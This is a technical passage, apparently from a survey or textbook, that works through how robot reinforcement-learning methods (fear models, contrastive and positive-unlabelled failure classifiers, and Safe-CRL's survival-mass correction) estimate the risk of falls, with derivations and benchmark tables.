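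The ledge example shows how a window can be too short or too long. A robot at 3 m/s with a controller that acts every 0.1 seconds covers 1.5 m in five steps, but it needs 2.25 m to stop. If it drives over the edge without braking, a window of five steps labels the stretch from 2.25 m to 1.5 m before the edge as safe, although the robot can no longer stop there. A window of 20 steps labels the last 6 m as unsafe, although the robot can still stop during the first 3.75 m. Some robots will stop in time, and if they fail much later, their states go into the safe buffer. The classifier then receives both labels for the same stretch and learns a value in between.

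A wide window can also reduce the reward the agent earns, and one of the paper's theorems bounds this loss. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states. Training with a perfect fear model then lowers the average reward by at most λε. In Adventure Seeker λ was 40, so at ε = 0.01 the bound is 0.4 per step, out of a maximum of 1. Widening the window turns more states into danger states and so raises ε. This is harmless if good behaviour never comes near a failure, but a robot that must sweep the floor beside the ledge has to spend time in danger states.

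On three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a violation, the fear model raised the score in all three but did not always make the agent safer. In Seaquest, the agents lost lives about as often as before and scored more between losses.

Lipton and colleagues describe the fear model's output as the probability that a state leads to a violation within k steps, but they train on equal numbers of danger and safe states, which inflates it. If danger states make up 1% of the record, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 1%, and an output of 0.1 to about 0.1%. This inflation matters little when the output is used as a penalty, because the designer tunes λ anyway. But a risk threshold of 0.5 on the same output would reject actions that are safe 99 times out of 100.

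### Comparing failures with everything

Zhang and Guo's classifier avoids the window method's need to label some states safe. They posted the method as a preprint in 2022, and it appeared at the Conference on Robots and Vision in 2026. In a later abstract, they describe the model as "a binary classifier based on contrastive sampling". It compares a failing set, which holds pairs from trajectories that ended in a violation, with an overall set, which holds pairs from all trajectories. Because the overall set includes failures, none of its pairs have to be labeled safe.

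Write x for a state-action pair and π for the share of all pairs that belong to failing trajectories. (The letter has nothing to do with policies here.) Training maximises

π · E_fail[log F(x)] + E_all[log(1 − F(x))]

where F is the classifier's output, E_fail is the average over the failing set and E_all is the average over the overall set. For a single pair x, this comes to

π · p(x | fail) · log F + p(x) · log(1 − F)

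Setting the derivative to zero, as for the ordinary contrastive classifier, gives

F / (1 − F) = π · p(x | fail) / p(x)

By Bayes' rule, the right-hand side is the probability that a trajectory containing x ends in a violation. The classifier's odds therefore equal this risk, so F = risk / (1 + risk).

A risk can't exceed 1, so the odds can't exceed 1 and F can't exceed 0.5. For example, if a pair always ends in a violation, all its occurrences belong to both the failing set and the overall set. Once π scales the failing set to its proper size, the pair is equally common in both, and no classifier can do better than even odds. An ordinary network output can exceed 0.5, however, and at F = 0.8 the formula would give a "risk" of 4. Zhang and Guo therefore rescale the output to lie between 0 and 0.5. The network must include this scaling during training. Halving the outputs of a network trained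 without it would turn a correct F of 0.23 into 0.115, and a risk of 0.3 into 0.13.

The conversion also makes high risks sensitive to small errors in F. Zhang and Guo stop an episode when the predicted risk exceeds 0.9, which corresponds to F = 0.474. Risks from 0.9 to 1 correspond to values of F between 0.474 and 0.5, so an error of 0.01 in F near the top of this range changes the risk by almost 0.04, compared with 0.01 when F is near zero.

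Unlike a safety critic, the classifier does not discount future risk. A violation 400 steps ahead counts as much as one at the next step, and an output of 0.3 means a 30% chance of failing at some point in the episode. But like a critic trained on the replay buffer, it measures risk under the policies that produced the data.

### The share of failures

All of this depends on π. Suppose failing trajectories contribute 10% of the pairs, and one pair is three times as common in them as it is overall. Its risk is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the ideal F is 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23.

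Now suppose that a programmer draws equally many examples from each set and leaves out the weight. The classifier then learns the bare ratio. Without the cap, its odds would be 3 and F would be 0.75. With the cap, the best it can do is F = 0.5, and the predicted risk is 1. Other pairs fare no better:

| How common the pair is in failing trajectories, relative to all | True risk | F with the correct weight | Predicted risk with equal sampling and the cap |
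|---|---|---|---|
| Half as common | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Equally common | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 3 times as common | 0.30 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 10 times as common | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 |

With equal sampling, the classifier rates every pair of average or higher risk as certain to fail. A stopping threshold of 0.9 would then end an episode at a true risk of 0.09, below the average. The cap makes this mistake harder to repair because it gives all the pairs in the lower three rows the same value. Without the cap, one could multiply the odds by π after training and recover 0.3 from 3.

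The 2022 preprint does not make clear which of these a reader would get. Its objective includes p(y = 1), the weight called π here, but Zhang and Guo don't say what value to use or how to estimate it. Their algorithm draws risky pairs from one store and past transitions from another, with no stated proportion between them. An implementation could apply the weight by sampling one failing pair for every ten from the overall set in this example, or by multiplying the first term of the loss by 0.1. But failures become rarer as the policy improves, so a value that was right at the start of training will be too high later.

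Another problem with the definition is that the preprint describes p(y = 1) as the probability of an unsafe trajectory, whereas Bayes' rule requires the share of pairs that come from unsafe trajectories. The two differ because a violation cuts a trajectory short. Suppose that 10% of trajectories fail after 100 steps each, while the rest run for 1,000 steps. The failing ones then supply only 10 of every 910 pairs, or 1.1%. Suppose also that every trajectory starts with the same pair, so its risk must be 0.1. This pair makes up 1/100 of the failing set and 1/910 of the overall set, a ratio of 9.1. Multiplying this ratio by 1.1% gives the correct risk of 0.1. Multiplying it by 10%, the share of trajectories, gives 0.91, which would end every episode at its first step if the threshold were 0.9.

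### Only the last pair before the violation

The preprint's text defines a positive example as any state-action pair from a trajectory that leads to an unsafe state. But when a step causes a violation, the printed algorithm adds only that step's pair to the store of risky pairs, not the earlier ones, and ends the trajectory. The algorithm also accepts an initial set of unsafe examples, which could include more than violating steps, and the experiments may have stored more pairs than the printed version does.

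If the algorithm is taken literally and the failing set contains only final pairs, the odds measure the chance of failing at the current step rather than at some later point in the episode. That is a window of one step, and Lipton and colleagues found that even five was too short for Cart-Pole. At the ledge, the only positive examples would come from the last 0.3 m. A network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so the robot might get some warning at 0.5 m, but there is no reason to expect any at 2.25 m.

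The narrow version also makes the contrastive construction unnecessary. The record shows whether each step caused an immediate violation, so an ordinary classifier could learn the immediate risk directly from every recorded step, without a guessed weight or a cap.

A smaller detail makes matters worse. The algorithm leaves the loop before it adds the violating transition to the general history, so the overall set lacks exactly the pairs that make up the failing set. The cap at 0.5 relied on each failure being in both. If r is the true chance of an immediate violation, the odds now approach

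(1 − π) · r / (1 − r)

instead of r. Violating steps are usually a tiny share of all steps, so the first factor is close to 1. A true risk of 0.1 becomes 0.11, which hardly matters, but 0.3 becomes 0.43 and anything above about 0.5 becomes 1. The correction is easy, since one only has to store the transition before leaving the loop.

The harm from the short window depends on how the agent uses the prediction. Zhang and Guo subtract the predicted risk from the reward, and the critic that estimates future reward then propagates this penalty to earlier steps, much as a safety critic would. The policy can therefore still learn to avoid danger from late warnings. The rule that stops an episode lacks this propagation, so with one-step labels it would often trigger when the fall is already certain.

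### The positive-unlabelled loss

Statisticians had met the missing negatives before, in tasks such as retrieval and the detection of outliers, where someone has confirmed a few positive examples and the rest of the data carries no labels. Positive-unlabelled learning keeps the loss that an ordinary classifier would have and rewrites the part that needs negatives. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) credits the basic derivation to du Plessis and colleagues. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, made it work with large neural networks. (In this literature "risk" means the expected loss of a classifier, not the chance of a violation.)

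Let G(x) be the classifier's output, and let π again be the share of positives, which these authors call the class prior. With confirmed negatives, the loss would be

π · E_fail[−log G] + (1 − π) · E_safe[−log(1 − G)]

The second average is unavailable because there is no safe set. But the overall data is a mixture of failing and safe pairs in the proportions π and 1 − π, so any average over it splits in the same way. Rearranging gives

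(1 − π) · E_safe[−log(1 − G)] = E_all[−log(1 − G)] − π · E_fail[−log(1 − G)]

and everything on the right can be measured. In terms of counts, suppose that 1,000 unlabelled pairs include 100 failures that nobody has marked. Treating all 1,000 as safe charges the classifier wrongly for those 100. The confirmed failures show how large that charge is on average, so one subtracts it 100 times.

For the pair that is three times as common in failing trajectories, with π = 0.1, the loss puts a weight of 0.3 on −log G and a weight of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 on −log(1 − G). The minimum is at G = 0.3, which is the risk itself, so the output needs no conversion from odds and is not capped at 0.5. Zhang and Guo's objective omits the subtraction, so its weights are 0.3 and 1. The two losses are otherwise identical, and with unlimited data they give the same risk estimate.

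The right-hand side above represents a loss on safe pairs, which can't be negative, but with limited data the subtraction can make its estimate negative. For example, a flexible network can memorise the confirmed failures and give them G = 0.999, while giving nearly everything else 0.01. The average of −log(1 − G) is then 6.9 on the failures and about 0.01 on the unlabelled pairs, so the estimate is 0.01 − 0.1 × 6.9 = −0.68. Pushing G still closer to 1 on the memorised examples lowers the loss further, without limit, so training encourages memorisation.

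Kiryo and colleagues put a floor under the estimate:

loss = π · E_fail[−log G] + max{0, E_all[−log(1 − G)] − π · E_fail[−log(1 − G)]}

In practice, the algorithm checks each small batch. If the estimated loss on safe pairs has fallen too far below zero, it takes a step that raises the loss, which undoes some of the memorising. The floor makes the estimated loss slightly too high on average, but this bias provably shrinks exponentially as the sample sizes grow, provided that the classifier's true loss on safe pairs stays above zero.

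To show the effect, they trained a small network to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 confirmed even digits and 59,900 unlabelled ones. Without the floor, the training loss went negative, and the error on new digits fell at first but ended higher than that of an ordinary classifier trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits. The network trained with the floor had the lowest final test loss of the three.

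It may seem odd that a method without negatives could beat one that has them. Kiryo and colleagues explain that a very large unlabelled sample can determine the loss on negatives more precisely than a few confirmed ones. The rough condition is

π/√P + 1/√U < (1 − π)/√N

where P, U and N are the numbers of positive, unlabelled and negative examples. With π = 0.1, 100 failing pairs and 10,000 unlabelled pairs, the left side is 0.02, and ordinary learning would need more than about 2,000 confirmed safe pairs to do better. This is encouraging for robots, which produce unlabelled steps by the thousand. But the condition compares upper limits on the error, and it holds for fairly simple models and for a class of losses that excludes the logarithmic one. It also assumes independent examples. A hundred pairs from five falls are far from independent, because neighbouring steps of the same fall are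 nearly identical.

The digit experiment differs from predicting robot failures in two more ways. About half of all digits are even, whereas unsafe pairs may be one in a hundred or fewer. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* addresses this imbalance, along with positives in the unlabelled set that are hard to tell from negatives. The digit experiment also used the sigmoid loss, which is bounded and easier to train with. This loss works for decisions but not for estimating risk. Its expected value is lowest at an output of 0 or 1, depending on whether the true probability is below or above one half, so a pair with a risk of 0.3 would get an output of 0. A risk predictor needs something like the logarithmic loss, which has no upper bound and so makes the floor more important.

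### What both methods assume

Both methods take π as given, and a wrong value affects both in the same way. If π is really 0.1 and the designer sets it to 0.2, the predicted risk of the pair doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. Kiryo and colleagues assume throughout that π is known and cite methods for estimating it from the positive and unlabelled data.

Both also need an overall set that includes the failures in their natural proportion. An easy mistake is to sort pairs into "positive" and "everything else", which removes the failures from the second group. Zhang and Guo (2026), in *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, do this when they use the positive-unlabelled loss to rate short sequences of actions. They count a pair as positive if a violation follows within ten steps, and as unlabelled otherwise. If the classifier is supposed to predict a violation within ten steps, ordinary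 classification would have been correct, because the unlabelled group contains no failures. The positive-unlabelled loss still subtracts a correction for failures in that group, which causes the same distortion as before, (1 − π) · r / (1 − r), and makes high risks come out too high.

Zhang and Guo call these pairs unlabelled because a decision can bring the robot close to a violation without causing one. On that reading, "positive" means a dangerous decision, and the unlabelled pairs include some of these. But the confirmed positives then have to be a fair sample of all dangerous decisions, including those that ended well. This is doubtful, because the ones that ended well probably involved more room, less speed or a better recovery. The share π also has to include dangerous decisions that left no trace in the record, so it can't be found by counting violations. Their paper gives no value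 for it.

The two methods fail differently when data is scarce. Zhang and Guo's contrastive objective adds two terms and subtracts nothing, so memorising a few failures can't drive its loss below zero, though it can still overfit in the ordinary way. The positive-unlabelled loss gives the risk directly and spreads it over the full range from 0 to 1, but it needs the floor to be stable. The contrastive objective is probably easier to train with few failures and a large network, as long as the weight is right.

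If every run reaches a known outcome, the special losses aren't really necessary. The record of outcomes gives the exact share of failing pairs and provides the negatives, so an ordinary classifier can estimate the same risk with fewer assumptions. The special losses become useful when many runs have no outcome, which happens often when a robot stops whenever its predicted risk is high.

Suppose that out of 1,000 runs of equal length, 50 end in a fall, 750 finish and a safety rule stops the other 200. Labelling the stopped runs as safe would teach the classifier that the situations it flagged were harmless. Leaving them unlabelled is better, but the share of runs that would have failed could then be anywhere from 5% to 25%. For a pair three times as common in failing runs as in all runs, the risk could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.75. The 50 recorded falls are also a skewed sample because they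 include only falls that the rule failed to prevent. A designer can narrow the range by letting a random selection of the flagged runs continue in simulation. If 60 of 100 such runs fall, the estimated share of failures is about 17% and the pair's estimated risk is about 0.5. The new falls also provide examples of failures that the rule had prevented.

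## Contrastive prediction of future states when failure ends the episode

The classifiers described so far compare the actions in failing runs with the actions in all runs. Contrastive learning can also compare the states that followed an action with randomly chosen states, which gives a model of where the robot will be later. Researchers developed such models to get robots to a goal. The standard form of these models doesn't account for the fact that a run has no more states after a fall. Accounting for this requires one extra term, which is an estimate of risk.

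### Learning which states come next

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy receives the current state and a goal, such as a position on the floor. *C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020) treats this as a prediction problem. If a model can predict which states tend to follow each action, the policy can choose the action that makes reaching the goal most likely.

Their classifier takes a state, an action and a candidate state. For a positive example, the learner picks a recorded state and action, draws a number of steps H, and looks up the state that the robot reached H steps later in the same run. H comes from a geometric distribution,

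P(H = h) = (1 − γ) γ^(h−1) for h = 1, 2, 3, …

which favours the near future. At γ = 0.99 the average draw is 100 steps, and half of the draws are 69 steps or fewer. For a negative example, the learner keeps the same state and action but takes the candidate at random from the whole record, so it usually comes from another run.

As with any contrastive classifier, the ideal odds equal a ratio of densities, here p⁺(g | s, a) / p(g). The numerator is the density of state g in the discounted future after taking action a in state s, and the denominator is its density in the whole record. Suppose a charging dock accounts for 1% of all recorded states, 8% of the discounted future after a left turn and 2% after a right turn. The odds are then 8 and 2, so a robot that needs to recharge should turn left. The 1% is the same for both turns, so it doesn't affect the choice.

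This simple version predicts future states under the policies that collected the data. To predict them under a new policy, C-learning uses a bootstrapped version that also counts random states as partly positive, in proportion to the classifier's own odds one step later. In a small continuous grid world, with data from other policies, its prediction error was 14% lower than that of Q-learning, a standard way to learn values by bootstrapping. On a simulated walking robot, a model trained to predict only the next state and applied repeatedly built up errors over long horizons, while the classifier stayed accurate because it predicts the distant state directly.

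Adding up the predicted density over a region gives the probability that the robot is there at a randomly drawn future moment. The sum over the unsafe states is a poor measure of risk, because a violation ends the episode. The robot therefore spends at most one step in an unsafe state, and at γ = 0.99 no single step has more than 1% of the total weight. A fall changes the future mainly by removing the steps that would have followed it.

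### InfoNCE and contrastive reinforcement learning

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, simplified the method by dropping the bootstrapping and splitting the classifier into two networks. One turns the state and action into a vector φ(s, a), and the other turns a future state into a vector ψ(g). The score f is the inner product of the two vectors, and a high score means g is likely to follow. The policy learns to choose actions with a high score for its given goal.

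Their main version uses a yes-or-no loss like that of C-learning. A variant uses InfoNCE, which later work has favoured. Take a batch of B state-action pairs x_1, …, x_B, each with a future state g_i from its own run. The loss for pair i is

ℓ_i = −log [ exp f(x_i, g_i) / Σ_j exp f(x_i, g_j) ]

where the sum runs over all B future states in the batch. The network has to pick out the future that belongs to x_i from a line-up in which the other B − 1 futures act as negatives. In a batch of four, equal scores give the right future a probability of 0.25 and a loss of 1.39. If its score rises to 2 while the others stay at 0, the probability becomes 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.34.

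With enough data, the best score is

f(x, g) = log [ p⁺(g | x) / p(g) ] + c(x)

The offset c(x) remains because adding the same constant to every candidate future state's score leaves the loss unchanged. Since x includes the action, the offset could differ between two actions, which would make their scores incomparable. Implementations therefore add a penalty to keep the offset from varying. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the reverse form of InfoNCE, which fixes the future state and sums over state-action pairs. The remaining constant then depends only on the future state and can't affect the choice of action.

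Contrastive reinforcement learning did well without a hand-written reward. In the 2022 experiments, it was the only method to solve the hardest simulated task with direct state readings, moving an object from one bin to another with a robot arm. Kevin Wang and colleagues showed in 2025 that it keeps improving as the networks grow to 64 layers. Researchers in later safety work have tried to repair their version, Scaling-CRL.

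### How rescaling hides a failure

The theory behind these methods assumes that episodes never end, so the probabilities of H add up to 1 and every draw of H corresponds to a state. If the robot fails after L more valid steps, draws greater than L have no corresponding state. The standard procedure is to sample only from the L remaining states, with their weights rescaled to add up to 1.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, show what goes missing. Before rescaling, the weights of the L valid states add up to

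Ẑ = 1 − γ^L

The average of Ẑ over the runs that follow a state and action is the survival mass, Z. It is the probability that a future moment, drawn with discounting, comes before failure. Rescaling multiplies the weight of every state in a run by 1/Ẑ, which matters most for the shortest runs. At γ = 0.99 the figures are:

| Valid steps before failure | Ẑ | Inflation, 1/Ẑ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 100 |
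| 10 | 0.096 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 0.993 | 1.01 |

Suppose a goal lies next to a ledge. One action starts a dash that reaches the goal at step 6, but the robot is moving so fast that, after five steps in the goal region, it goes over the edge at step 11. Another action starts a detour that reaches the goal at step 100, and the robot stays there until the record ends at step 500. The dash's steps at the goal have a total weight of γ^5 − γ^10, or 0.047, and the detour's have a total weight of γ^99 − γ^500, or 0.363, so the detour is nearly eight times better. After rescaling, the dash has 0.047/0.096 = 0.49 and the detour has 0.363/0.993 = 0.37, so the policy would learn to dash.

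Li, Duan and colleagues expect this to cause two problems. Early in training, most runs are short and end in a fall. The learner gives full weight to the states just before each fall as goals that the robot reached, so the policy can get stuck repeating the behaviour that led to the fall, which they call catastrophic failure bootstrapping. Later, the agent may reach its goals but fail soon afterwards. They show simulated robots that arrive and then fall at once, or collide with a moving obstacle.

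### The two corrections in Safe-CRL

Write μ(g | x) for the density of state g in the future of x, counting only moments before failure and without rescaling. Li, Duan and colleagues prove that this is the correct value of x for the goal g, if the agent earns 1 − γ for each step at the goal and nothing after a failure. It splits into two factors,

μ(g | x) = Z(x) · μ̄(g | x)

where μ̄ has the same shape as μ but totals 1. InfoNCE can learn only a distribution that totals 1, so at best it learns μ̄.

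Scaling-CRL doesn't achieve even that, because it rescales each run before averaging. Suppose the same state and action lead to a fall after 10 valid steps half the time and to 500 safe steps otherwise. The short runs should supply 0.096/(0.096 + 0.993), or about 9%, of the future states in the average, but rescaling raises their share to 50%.

To undo this, Safe-CRL multiplies each pair's loss by the mass of its own run:

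L = (1/B) Σ_i Ẑ_i ℓ_i

In a single run, the rescaled density of future states is the true density divided by Ẑ, and the weight exactly cancels this division. Averaging over runs therefore gives μ, and InfoNCE learns its shape, μ̄. The negatives keep their ordinary proportions, so p(g) still doesn't depend on the action.

The factor Z(x) is still missing. With the offset held constant, the best score after the first correction is

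f(x, g) = log μ̄(g | x) − log p(g) = log μ(g | x) − log Z(x) − log p(g)

Adding log Z(x) to the score gives log μ(g | x) − log p(g). Since p(g) is the same for every action, this sum ranks actions in the same order as their correct values. The logarithms of the rescaled densities are −0.72 for the dash and −1.01 for the detour, so the dash ranks higher. Adding log Z lowers the dash to −3.07 and leaves the detour at −1.01, so the detour then ranks higher.

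Safe-CRL learns Z with a separate four-layer network. For each recorded pair, it draws a new H and sets the label to 1 if the run had no failure up to step H and 0 otherwise. The average label is Z, so the ordinary logistic loss is enough. This is the plain classifier trained on finished runs, with a random horizon instead of a fixed one.

The coefficient of log Z is 1 because the value is a product of two factors, so in theory it needs no tuning. Li, Duan and colleagues also tried 0.2 and 5. Larger coefficients generally made the robots survive longer, but the effect on reaching goals varied by task.

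### The same quantity as a safety critic's

One minus the survival mass is the probability that failure comes at or before the randomly drawn step. If failure happens at step T, the probability of drawing T or more is γ^(T−1). Averaging over runs, with 0 for those that never fail, gives

1 − Z = E[γ^(T−1)]

A safety critic that assigns the cost to the unsafe state itself, as in the recursion given earlier, has the value E[γ^T], which is γ times the contrastive value. For a failure at step 11 with γ = 0.99, the critic's value is 0.895 and the contrastive value is 0.904. If the critic instead assigns the cost to the action that leads into the unsafe state, as in Zhang and Guo's setting, the two values are identical.

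Survival mass therefore has the weaknesses of discounted risk. A fall that is certain to happen in 300 steps reduces Z only to 0.95. As Li, Duan and colleagues state in their definitions, the estimate also describes the mixture of policies in the replay buffer, not the current policy alone.

Safe-CRL differs from a safety critic mainly in its training, which uses whole runs and no bootstrapping. Li, Duan and colleagues tested whether this matters by learning Z with a bootstrapped critic instead. The bootstrapped version did much worse on a simulated car task and a humanoid robot task, but was competitive on the four-legged robot tasks. This supports learning from whole runs when they are available, although the test covered only a few tasks with three random seeds.

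The logarithm also affects how the policy weighs risk. Raising the survival mass from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69 to an action's score, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.11. Training therefore pushes the policy strongly away from behaviour that almost always ends in a fall, but much more weakly to remove the last few per cent of risk. The method sets no limit on how often the robot may fail.

### Twelve simulated tasks

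Li, Duan and colleagues compared Safe-CRL with Scaling-CRL on twelve simulated tasks. In Point Goal and Car Goal, a small vehicle drives to one goal after another among obstacles, hazard zones and moving objects, and entering any of these ends the run. The other ten tasks use a four-legged Ant or a two-legged Humanoid and have a fixed goal. A fall ends the run in all ten. Entering a hazard zone also ends it in the four Pitfall tasks. Touching a maze wall does not count as a failure. To make falls more common, the researchers reduced ground friction from 1.0 to 0.6 and weakened the Humanoid's motors for both methods.

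The policy and critic networks had 64 layers, except in Point Goal and Car Goal, where they had 8. Runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, the discount factor was 0.99, and each result is an average over five random seeds. Time at goal is the number of steps the robot spends in the goal region. Survival time is the number of steps before a failure or the time limit. Goal coverage is the share of runs that reach the goal at least once. Each cell lists the Scaling-CRL result first and the Safe-CRL result second.

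| Task | Time at goal (steps) | Survival time (steps) | Goal coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 1.9 → 2.0 | 555 → 632 | 81.6 → 83.0 |
| Car Goal | 2.2 → 2.4 | 465 → 550 | 74.2 → 79.7 |
| Ant Goal | 277 → 684 | 422 → 911 | 87.2 → 81.0 |
| Ant H-Maze | 391 → 413 | 587 → 796 | 58.3 → 54.0 |
| Ant Cross Maze | 216 → 314 | 426 → 785 | 56.1 → 46.0 |
| Ant Big Maze | 122 → 371 | 300 → 768 | 62.4 → 51.8 |
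| Ant Big Pitfall | 117 → 452 | 295 → 821 | 72.9 → 62.7 |
| Ant Hardest Pitfall | 109 → 348 | 491 → 847 | 41.8 → 51.3 |
| Humanoid Goal | 22 → 266 | 146 → 386 | 60.9 → 78.5 |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 0.6 → 200 | 130 → 374 | 5.6 → 31.9 |
| Humanoid Loop Pitfall | 14 → 493 | 121 → 638 | 53.7 → 68.0 |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 8 → 474 | 112 → 647 | 30.8 → 66.7 |

Survival time and time at goal rose in every task, but on Point Goal and Ant H-Maze the gain in time at goal was smaller than the variation between seeds. The Humanoid improved most. Under Scaling-CRL it reached the goal in 61% of Humanoid Goal runs but stayed there for only 22 steps on average, which is consistent with arriving and then falling.

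These robots are still far from safe. Humanoid Goal runs lasted an average of 386 steps out of 1,000, so at most 38.6% can have lasted the full time, and at least 61% ended in failure. Even in Ant Goal, the best case, at least 9% of runs failed.

Goal coverage fell in five tasks, all with the Ant: Ant Goal, H-Maze, Cross Maze, Big Maze and Big Pitfall. In the last three it fell by about ten percentage points. Li, Duan and colleagues point out that time at goal still rose in these tasks, so Safe-CRL does not improve survival simply by giving up on goals. But a robot that only has to touch the goal once would have done so more often under the old method. The correct value, μ, increases with time at the goal, so a robot can raise it by attempting fewer risky approaches and staying at the goal longer after its other approaches.

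A separate test with 16-layer networks (8 layers for Car Goal) and three seeds shows which correction does the work:

| Version | Time at goal, Humanoid Goal | Survival time, Humanoid Goal | Time at goal, Ant Big Maze | Time at goal, Ant Hardest Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling-CRL | 13.8 | 113.9 | 89.7 | 98.5 |
| Mass-weighted loss only | 28.3 | 146.1 | 91.4 | 113.2 |
| Log survival mass only | 288.7 | 397.0 | 337.0 | 271.2 |
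| Both | 297.0 | 413.4 | 352.9 | 313.0 |

Most of Safe-CRL's benefit comes from the log term, which adds a risk estimate to the score for reaching the goal. On Humanoid Goal, this term alone raises time at goal from 13.8 to 288.7 steps. Adding the mass-weighted loss brings it to 297.0, a gain well within the variation between seeds. The small gain makes sense because the weighting changes the learned distribution only where the same state and action lead to runs of very different lengths. If an action always leads to a fall after about ten steps, all of its runs have similar weights, so weighting them hardly changes the shape of their average.

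The survival term also helps more when the robot has to continue after reaching a goal. In Point Goal, Safe-CRL's advantage in survival time was 13.8% when a new goal appeared after each success and 5.0% when the goal stayed in place. In Car Goal, the advantages were 18.3% and 2.2%.

The extra network adds only about 4.2% to the number of parameters and 2.8% to the training time. Safe-CRL with 8 layers did at least as well as Scaling-CRL with 64 layers on all ten Ant and Humanoid tasks. Deeper networks still helped on the hardest tasks, and performance on Humanoid U-Maze kept improving up to 256 layers.

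The comparison leaves out methods that limit an expected cost. Li, Duan and colleagues argue that those methods solve a different problem because they need an explicit cost signal and a constraint. However, the failure bit could serve as a binary cost, as it does for Thananjeyan and colleagues and for Zhang and Guo. Including those methods would show whether the contrastive method combines goals and safety better than they do, or only better than other versions of itself.

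### Exploration and goal similarity

Safe-CRL does not change how the agent explores. Li, Duan and colleagues mapped the agent's success rate by goal position and found that it differed even between mirrored positions. In Humanoid Loop Pitfall, the robot reached goals behind it on the right more often than goals behind it on the left.

Bastankhah and colleagues study what drives exploration in contrastive reinforcement learning when the agent has a single goal and gets no reward. Assuming that training makes φ(s, a) equal to the average of ψ over the states that follow, they prove that the policy maximises a hidden reward, the inner product between ψ of each state it visits and ψ of the goal. At the start of training, all states have similar vectors, so they all resemble the goal. When the agent searches a region without finding the goal, further training makes that region less similar to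 the goal, and the agent moves on. Once the agent has found the goal, the states along the successful path become more similar to the goal.

The theory predicts that the agent will avoid a region with low goal similarity even if it lies close to the goal. A designer could therefore make exploration safer by lowering the similarity of a dangerous region, which would keep the agent out without a cost signal. Bastankhah and colleagues describe their results on using goal similarity for safety as preliminary. Their tests use two-dimensional mazes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which are much simpler than a humanoid on slippery ground.

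A designer also can't set a risk threshold on similarity to a goal, because it isn't a probability of failure. Their assumption averages over future states whose weights sum to 1. If failures ended the runs and the learner rescaled the remaining states' weights to sum to 1, this average would lose the survival mass too. Lowering a region's similarity requires knowing that the region is dangerous, which is what a risk predictor has to learn.

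### Runs that reach the time limit

Some runs end because time runs out, and nobody knows whether the robot would have fallen later. When Safe-CRL draws an H that extends past the end of such a run, it counts the robot as having survived. Li, Duan and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the survival mass too high.

The size of the error depends on the time limit. At γ = 0.99, about 10% of the draws in a full run of 1,000 steps extend past the end, but for a state 20 steps before the end, 82% do. With a limit of 100 steps, the share over the whole run would be about 63%, so most of the labels would be guesses. The mass-weighted loss treats this situation in the opposite way because it counts only states that exist. Twenty steps before the time limit, it gives a healthy robot's run a weight of 0.18, as if the robot were about to fall.

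Statisticians call such records right-censored, and survival analysis has a standard way to use them. Suppose 100 runs start from the same situation and 10 fail within 50 steps. Of the 90 that remain, 50 reach their time limit at that point and 40 continue, of which 4 fail in the next 50 steps. Counting the stopped runs as survivors gives a survival probability of 86% over 100 steps. Survival analysis instead estimates the probability of surviving each 50-step stretch from the runs still under observation, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

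Nguimatsia Tiofack, Schramm and colleagues (2026), in *SVL*, apply this idea to goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. Their network predicts a hazard h(t), the probability that the robot reaches the goal at step t if it hasn't done so before. Training maximises the likelihood of the record. A run that reaches the goal at step t contributes

log h(t) + Σ_(j<t) log(1 − h(j))

and a run whose record stops at step c without the goal contributes only

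Σ_(j≤c) log(1 − h(j))

so it provides evidence about the steps that were observed and none about later ones. The probability that the robot still hasn't arrived after step t is the product of the terms 1 − h(j) up to t. The value of an action is minus the discounted sum of these probabilities, so a later arrival means a lower value. On a very large simulated maze with camera images, Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues report a success rate of 61% for a two-level version, against 47% for contrastive reinforcement learning.

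"Survival" has nearly the opposite meaning here. In SVL, a robot survives as long as it has not reached its goal, so the method tries to make survival short. The mathematics would work equally well with failure as the event. A network could predict the hazard of failing at each step, and the survival mass would follow as

Z = Σ_h (1 − γ) γ^(h−1) · Pr(no failure up to step h)

Li, Duan and colleagues suggest that future work borrow SVL's treatment of time limits. But this would not handle runs that a safety rule has stopped, because survival analysis assumes that the stopped runs were no more dangerous than those that continued. That assumption is reasonable for a time limit but false for a rule that stops a run because its predicted risk is high.

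SVL's value also does not depend on anything that happens after arrival, which encourages the robot to arrive as fast as possible. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect on a Humanoid with 32-layer networks, which reached the goal in every run but lunged at it, fell on arrival and spent almost no time there. To prevent this, the paper counts the goal as reached only after k consecutive steps in the goal region. With k = 32, the Humanoid slowed down as it approached and spent nearly 600 of 1,000 steps at the goal. Small values of k did not help, since at k = 8 the robot was still almost certain to leave the goal region again.

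This figure is more than twice the 266 steps that Safe-CRL achieved on Humanoid Goal, but the numbers aren't comparable because Safe-CRL's Humanoid had weaker motors and less friction underfoot. Requiring the robot to stay at the goal teaches it to arrive gently and needs no failure signal, but it adds no separate penalty for falling on the way, whereas a survival term applies at every step, including those before arrival.

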